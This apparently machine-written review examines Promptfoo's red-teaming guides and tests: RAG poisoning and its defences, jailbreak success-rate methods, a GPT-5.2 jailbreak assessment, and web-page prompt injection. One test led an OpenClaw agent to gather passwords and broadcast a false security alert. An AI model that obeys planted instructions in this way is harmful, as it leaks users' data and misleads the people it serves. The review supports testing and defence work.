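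Dahal and Xiong had more mixed results with detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors caught 59 of 60 apparently successful attacks when there was one planted passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five. One forgery can stand out among genuine documents, but if all five retrieved passages are forgeries, they look consistent with one another. Outlier detection may therefore stop a careless attacker, but one who can plant several documents can defeat it.

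Webster also suggests that a simple relevance check can stop many poisoning attacks. That is doubtful, because a planted document has to be relevant to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues' attack still succeeded 74% to 78% of the time against a system that assesses the relevance of retrieved texts before using them.

Independent tests are especially useful here because they are rare. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers and found that researchers almost always tested their own defences, and that 108 of the papers reported an improvement. The table compares the two independent tests on Natural Questions. Both tests used a model to judge success.

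| Defence | Success rate in Zhang and colleagues | Success rate in Dahal and Xiong (one planted passage) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | Not tested |
| Norm | 61% | Not tested |
| Prompt telling the model to be cautious | Not tested | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 7% |

RobustRAG has the model answer from separate passages and then combines the answers, so one forged passage has less influence. TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and compares the rest with what the model already knows. Dahal and Xiong adapted both, so the columns don't replicate either method exactly, but the ranking is the same. Asking the model to be cautious made the results worse, which is another reason not to rely on the system prompt for security.

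TrustRAG looks promising, but its effect on ordinary answers is unclear. Dahal and Xiong also tried it on questions without poisoning, and their judging model could not classify 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers as correct or incorrect. A defence that makes answers vague will appear safe but be of little use. The tests also relied on general knowledge, which a model can check against what it learned in training. It can't do that for a company's leave policy, so TrustRAG may work less well on private documents.

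Webster suggests accepting documents only from approved sources and verifying where they came from. This deserves more attention than he gives it, because every poisoning attack requires a way to add text to the collection. Restricting who can add text works however convincing the forgery is, although it won't stop a malicious employee who already has permission.

### Promptfoo's poisoning utility

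Webster ends by recommending Promptfoo's own utility for testing a RAG system against poisoning. According to Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning*, the user supplies existing documents and may specify a goal, such as extracting keys. The utility produces altered copies and a summary file that lists each altered text with the result that would indicate a successful attack.

The user then has to add the altered documents to the assistant's collection, list the intended results in the RAG poisoning plugin's settings, and run a scan. It would be sensible to use a test copy of the collection, because otherwise real employees could receive the poisoned answers.

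A successful attack in this test shows that the assistant is vulnerable once a bad document is in its collection, but not that an outsider could put one there. Promptfoo also offers a shortcut that skips the search and places the documents directly in the prompt, which tests only the generation condition. The documentation's example attacks are the same five types as in Webster's post, so anyone worried about plain false statements should check that the altered documents include some.

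The utility also creates a confidentiality risk because it sends the full text of each document, the goal and the user's account email to a remote service, and it cannot run locally. If the user has switched off remote generation, the command stops with an error and sends nothing. A company testing whether its assistant leaks confidential files should therefore give the utility harmless samples instead of the real files.

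## Promptfoo's own tests, how-to guides and marketing

The RAG poisoning utility covers one kind of attack. Promptfoo's guides explain how to run a complete test, and three posts from December 2025 to March 2026 describe using the program to test real models and agents.

### How a test runs

LangChain is a code library for building applications on language models. Webster's *How to Red Team a LangChain Application* starts with a short Python script that passes each test message to the application and returns its reply. The developer then writes a settings file that describes the application, in this case a customer support agent for a company called Acme. Promptfoo uses the description to write test messages that suit the application.

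Next, Webster's example uses three plugins, which test for hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and recommendations of competitors. Each plugin generates five test cases, for a total of 15 basic messages. Two jailbreak strategies then rework these messages with an attacking model that refines its attempts.

One command generates the messages, sends them to the application and grades the replies. Another reports what failed. The developer fixes the problems, perhaps by requiring human approval for critical operations, and runs the test again.

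Webster's sample application is a one-line instruction to a model, with no documents or tools, so testing it would mostly measure the model itself. To test a real product, a developer needs to connect all of it, including the search, filters and tools.

Promptfoo published similar guides for Hugging Face and Ollama models in November 2024, and for Claude, GPT and Gemini in May and June 2025. Hugging Face is a site that hosts open models, and Ollama runs them on the user's own computer. These guides are about models rather than applications, so the main change is the target named in the settings file.

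Testing a bare model measures how well its maker trained it to refuse, while testing an application also covers the developer's work. The results can be very different, because a bare model has no customer records to leak and an application may block a reply that the bare model would give. Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* gives an idea of the difference. Orq, which makes a rival testing tool, attacked one agent with a minimal system prompt and another with explicit refusal rules. Promptfoo's attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the first and 8.4% against the second. The rules helped a lot, but 8.4% is still far too high for a system prompt to be the only protection.

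### What an attack success rate measures

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, published on 12 December 2025, is one of the most useful posts on the blog. It explains that attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, the choice of prompts and the grader.

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A researcher could legitimately report either figure, since real attackers often get many tries, but comparing one method's 87% over 100 attempts with another's 2% on a single attempt would be meaningless.

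Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, though. If an attack always succeeds on two goals out of 100 and never on the other 98, repeating it still succeeds on only 2% of goals.

Promptfoo takes its example of badly chosen prompts from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues (2026). They checked ten supposedly forbidden questions about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. One clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The benchmark containing these questions had reported success rates above 80% for the category, but a model hasn't failed if it answers a permitted question.

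Graders also make mistakes, and two equally accurate graders can make one system look much safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. Suppose half the attacks on each system succeed, and each system has a different grader that is right 80% of the time. The first grader detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. The second detects 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so it reports 60%.

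Later research suggests that this is a serious problem in practice. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that researchers rarely check their graders. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically flagged failures. Grading errors can also hide successful attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that most testing programs record an attack as failed when the grader can't evaluate the reply, for instance after a technical error.

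### GPT-5.2 on its first day

Promptfoo had published its own attack success rates the day before, in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025). Testing began less than half an hour after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Promptfoo sent 4,229 probes in 43 risk categories to the bare model with reasoning switched off, which took about 30 minutes on a laptop.

Some probes were direct harmful requests. Others used one of two jailbreak strategies, Meta or Hydra. Meta puts the whole attack into one message, while Hydra builds up to the request over several messages and adapts to the replies. Promptfoo repeated the test later that day with a low level of reasoning.

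| Attack | Reasoning off | Low reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 4.3% (9 of 210) | 5.2% |
| Meta | 61.0% (122 of 200) | 55.1% |
| Hydra | 78.5% (161 of 205) | 61.8% |

The successes included instructions for making an illegal drug and scripts for grooming children. Staff reviewed the results in the most serious categories themselves. The test is good evidence that jailbreaks could get seriously harmful text from GPT-5.2 on its release day, but the percentages are harder to interpret.

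Promptfoo counted an attack as successful if any of its probes worked, and did not say how many probes each attack had. If each direct request took one probe, the jailbreak attacks averaged about ten. With a 4.3% chance of success per try, at least one of ten independent direct requests would succeed about 36% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. The jailbreaks almost certainly helped, but the jump from 4.3% to 78.5% overstates how much.

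The second run also used 5,615 probes, about a third more than the first, because the strategies made more attempts against a more resistant model. Reasoning may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

The prompts covered 43 categories of widely varying seriousness, including biological weapons, profanity, politics and religion. One of the four published examples was a rude poem about Elon Musk. With low reasoning, profanity attacks succeeded 87% of the time. A single overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeeded in the dangerous categories.

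Promptfoo did not name the grader's model or give its error rates. In a post the next day, Promptfoo told readers to ask for both details and promoted its own graders as "tuned across millions of generations", again without giving error rates.

Promptfoo did not test any earlier model, so OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with GPT-5.2, is better evidence than Promptfoo's results that the model had become easier to jailbreak. On one jailbreak test in the card, where higher scores are safer, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976.

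Promptfoo also concluded that the model's long context window and adjustable reasoning don't fix prompt injection. The test used no web pages or planted documents, so it couldn't show this, though it may be true. Only four months earlier, D'Angelo had warned readers against confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking.

### Attacks through web pages

The two tests from 2026 do involve indirect prompt injection. Chhabria's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents* introduces a strategy that generates a web page to suit the agent's job, such as a travel blog for a travel assistant, and hides an instruction in a code comment, invisible text or an ordinary-looking paragraph. Promptfoo then asks the agent to visit the page and summarise it.

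To detect data theft, Promptfoo's server checks for a request to an address mentioned in the hidden instruction. This is much more reliable than ordinary grading because no model has to judge the result, but it can give a false positive if an agent contacts the address without sending anything private. For other failures, a model grades the agent's reply.

Chhabria says that instructions in ordinary paragraphs worked best, even against Claude and Gemini, and that invisible text worked against nearly every system Promptfoo tried. Claude resisted hidden comments better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. The post describes a test method well. Its claims are plausible, but they are weak evidence about particular models because Chhabria gives no success rates or number of trials, and the two GPT models were already old by February 2026.

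Kahadze followed one attack in more detail in *OpenClaw at Work*. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's computer and can browse the web, read and write files, and send messages. Kahadze gave it decoy documents and connected it to fake text-message, email and social media services on the same machine.

The attack had three phases:

1. Malicious pages got the agent to reveal what it could do, including reading files and running commands.
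2. The agent read local documents and wrote a new file containing passwords, a token and contact details.
3. A page got the agent to announce a false security incident to two phone contacts, an email list and a social media account.

Kahadze checked the fake services' logs and the files on the computer instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did. This is the most convincing part of the test, because an agent can report sending a message it never sent, or take an action without reporting it.

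The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Kahadze deliberately gave the agent broad permissions, followed a single chain of attacks and did not compare models or approval settings. The published settings also show that in the third phase, the user asked the agent to visit the page and complete a "drill" there. This partly invited the agent to follow the page's instructions, which made it easier to exploit than a request for a summary would have been.

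### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" explains why OpenClaw's combination of abilities is dangerous. Webster's *Testing AI's "Lethal Trifecta" with Promptfoo* lists the three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

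The OpenClaw agent had all three, but it did not complete a theft in the documented run. It collected passwords in one phase and sent messages in another, and the messages Kahadze published contained the false announcement, not the passwords. The announcement also shows a limit of Willison's idea, because sending it required untrusted content and an outward channel but no private data. An agent can therefore do real damage with only two of the three.

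Webster says the only way to stay safe is to avoid combining the three abilities. Since many applications need all three, he then recommends testing and fixed limits on the services an agent can use. One of his sample tests puts a fake secret in the model's private notes and a hidden instruction in a document, then checks whether the reply contains the secret. He says this catches the secret "in any form", but the rule matches only the exact characters, so an agent that encoded the secret or spelled it out with spaces would pass.

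### Comparisons with rival tools

Webster compared Promptfoo with two free rivals in June 2025. *Promptfoo vs Garak* says NVIDIA's garak has a static library of attacks with simple variations, offers limited support for agents, and focuses on single replies.

Webster's description of garak as "static" was already too simple, although he did mention some experimental modules. A December 2024 copy of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* described a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive tests. The rest of Webster's description is now out of date. NVIDIA says the current version works with full applications and labels its tests by OWASP category and by the EU's AI Act. One of garak's tests talks to an agent, looks for weaknesses in each of the agent's tools and writes attacks to exploit them.

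Webster's *Promptfoo vs PyRIT* says that PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, requires Python programming, and custom code to run in developers' automated pre-release checks. By October 2025, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* described a version that users could configure without writing Python. Microsoft's *PyRIT Command-Line Frontends* recommends it for automated checks. Webster's broader point, that PyRIT suits specialists, has held up better. Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, which assesses the July 2026 release, says that the tool still takes security expertise to use and that people have to review its false positives.

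Several outside comparisons exist, but they offer limited help. AppSec Santa repeats the claim that garak tests only models, which NVIDIA's documentation contradicts. Agent Security Index compares facts such as licences and release dates, but it has no laboratory results and doesn't name an overall winner.

Orq directly compared Promptfoo with DeepTeam and Orq's own tool, Evaluatorq. It used a panel of three models to regrade every attack, because the tools' own graders had counted from 14% fewer to 147% more successes than the panel. Against the agent with refusal rules, Evaluatorq's attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time, Promptfoo's 8.4% and DeepTeam's 4.6%. A higher figure means the tool found more weaknesses.

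Orq acknowledges its potential bias, and its test agents had no working tools to misuse. Its more useful finding is that the type of target accounted for 39% of the variation in results and the choice of tool for 17%. GOAT, one of Promptfoo's multi-turn strategies, succeeded 80% of the time against the poorly protected agent and 5% against the protected one. Developers would therefore do better to spend time on their defences than on choosing between these products.

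### Teaching and selling

Many of Promptfoo's explainers end by recommending Promptfoo. This has real advantages for the reader. An article on prompt injection is easier to understand, and to check, if the reader can run the attack on a test system that evening. Promptfoo published the settings and the command for its GPT-5.2 test, so anyone could try to repeat it. The two runs used 9,844 probes between them, just under the free edition's monthly limit of 10,000, if Promptfoo counts them the same way. (The user would still have to pay for the model.)

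The enthusiasm for automation is also more than a sales pitch. Microsoft's red team, which gives its tool PyRIT away for free, reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that PyRIT let it move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation.

Promptfoo earns money when companies worry about attacks and decide they need a testing platform. Its GPT-5.2 post leads with the 78.5% figure, emphasises that the first critical finding took five minutes, and ends by inviting readers to ask for the full report. Its post on the lethal trifecta names the safest option in one sentence and is mostly about using Promptfoo. This affects which advice gets the most space, but it doesn't make the advice wrong.

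CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that choosing certain tools makes some tests possible and rules out others, which can create a false sense of security. For example, a developer who runs every Promptfoo plugin could still miss an unsafe permission that no plugin covers.

The post on attack success rates is the best evidence that Promptfoo's commercial motive hasn't ruined its teaching. It gives readers nine questions that expose the weaknesses of Promptfoo's own headline figures, and a company that only wanted to alarm customers would have had little reason to publish it.

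### Reach and independence

Other organizations use and cite Promptfoo's writing and software, though this doesn't establish that the guides are accurate. Salesforce's documentation links to the jailbreaking guide. A tutorial by the security firm NVISO, *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), uses Promptfoo to attack a deliberately vulnerable application. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Promptfoo among the most widely adopted frameworks, along with garak and PyRIT.

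The company's own user counts are less reliable and can't be used to track its growth. In May 2025, Promptfoo claimed 75,000 open-source users and called itself the "closest thing to an industry standard". It celebrated 100,000 users on 10 June. Promptfoo's comparison with PyRIT, dated 27 June, gives a figure of more than 200,000, but the figure at the July funding round was 125,000 developers. Promptfoo may have been counting different things, or staff may have updated the comparison later, as they have with other posts.

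OpenAI's purchase raised a different concern, because Promptfoo now tests its owner's models. TinyFish argued that neutrality had been the product's main attraction, and noted that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's business platform. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* describes a problem of trust rather than compatibility. The program still works with OpenAI's competitors, but a company that uses several providers may prefer an independent tester.

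So far the founders appear to have kept their promises on open source and support for many providers. The program's licence hasn't changed, and in April 2026 Promptfoo still advertised comparisons with models from Anthropic and other providers. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in Promptfoo. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo to developers and offers large companies a separate managed service.

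Continued support for Claude or Gemini doesn't guarantee that Promptfoo will grade them fairly. According to TinyFish, the default grader ran on GPT-5 at the time of the deal, and Promptfoo warns in its post on success rates that models tend to favour their own output. This problem predates the purchase, but the purchase gives users another reason to check. Anyone using Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and a competitor should have a model from a third company grade the answers, and review a sample by hand.

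Promptfoo's willingness to criticise OpenAI is harder to judge. The GPT-5.2 test was unflattering but appeared three months before the deal, and the blog had published no newer test of an OpenAI model by August 2026.
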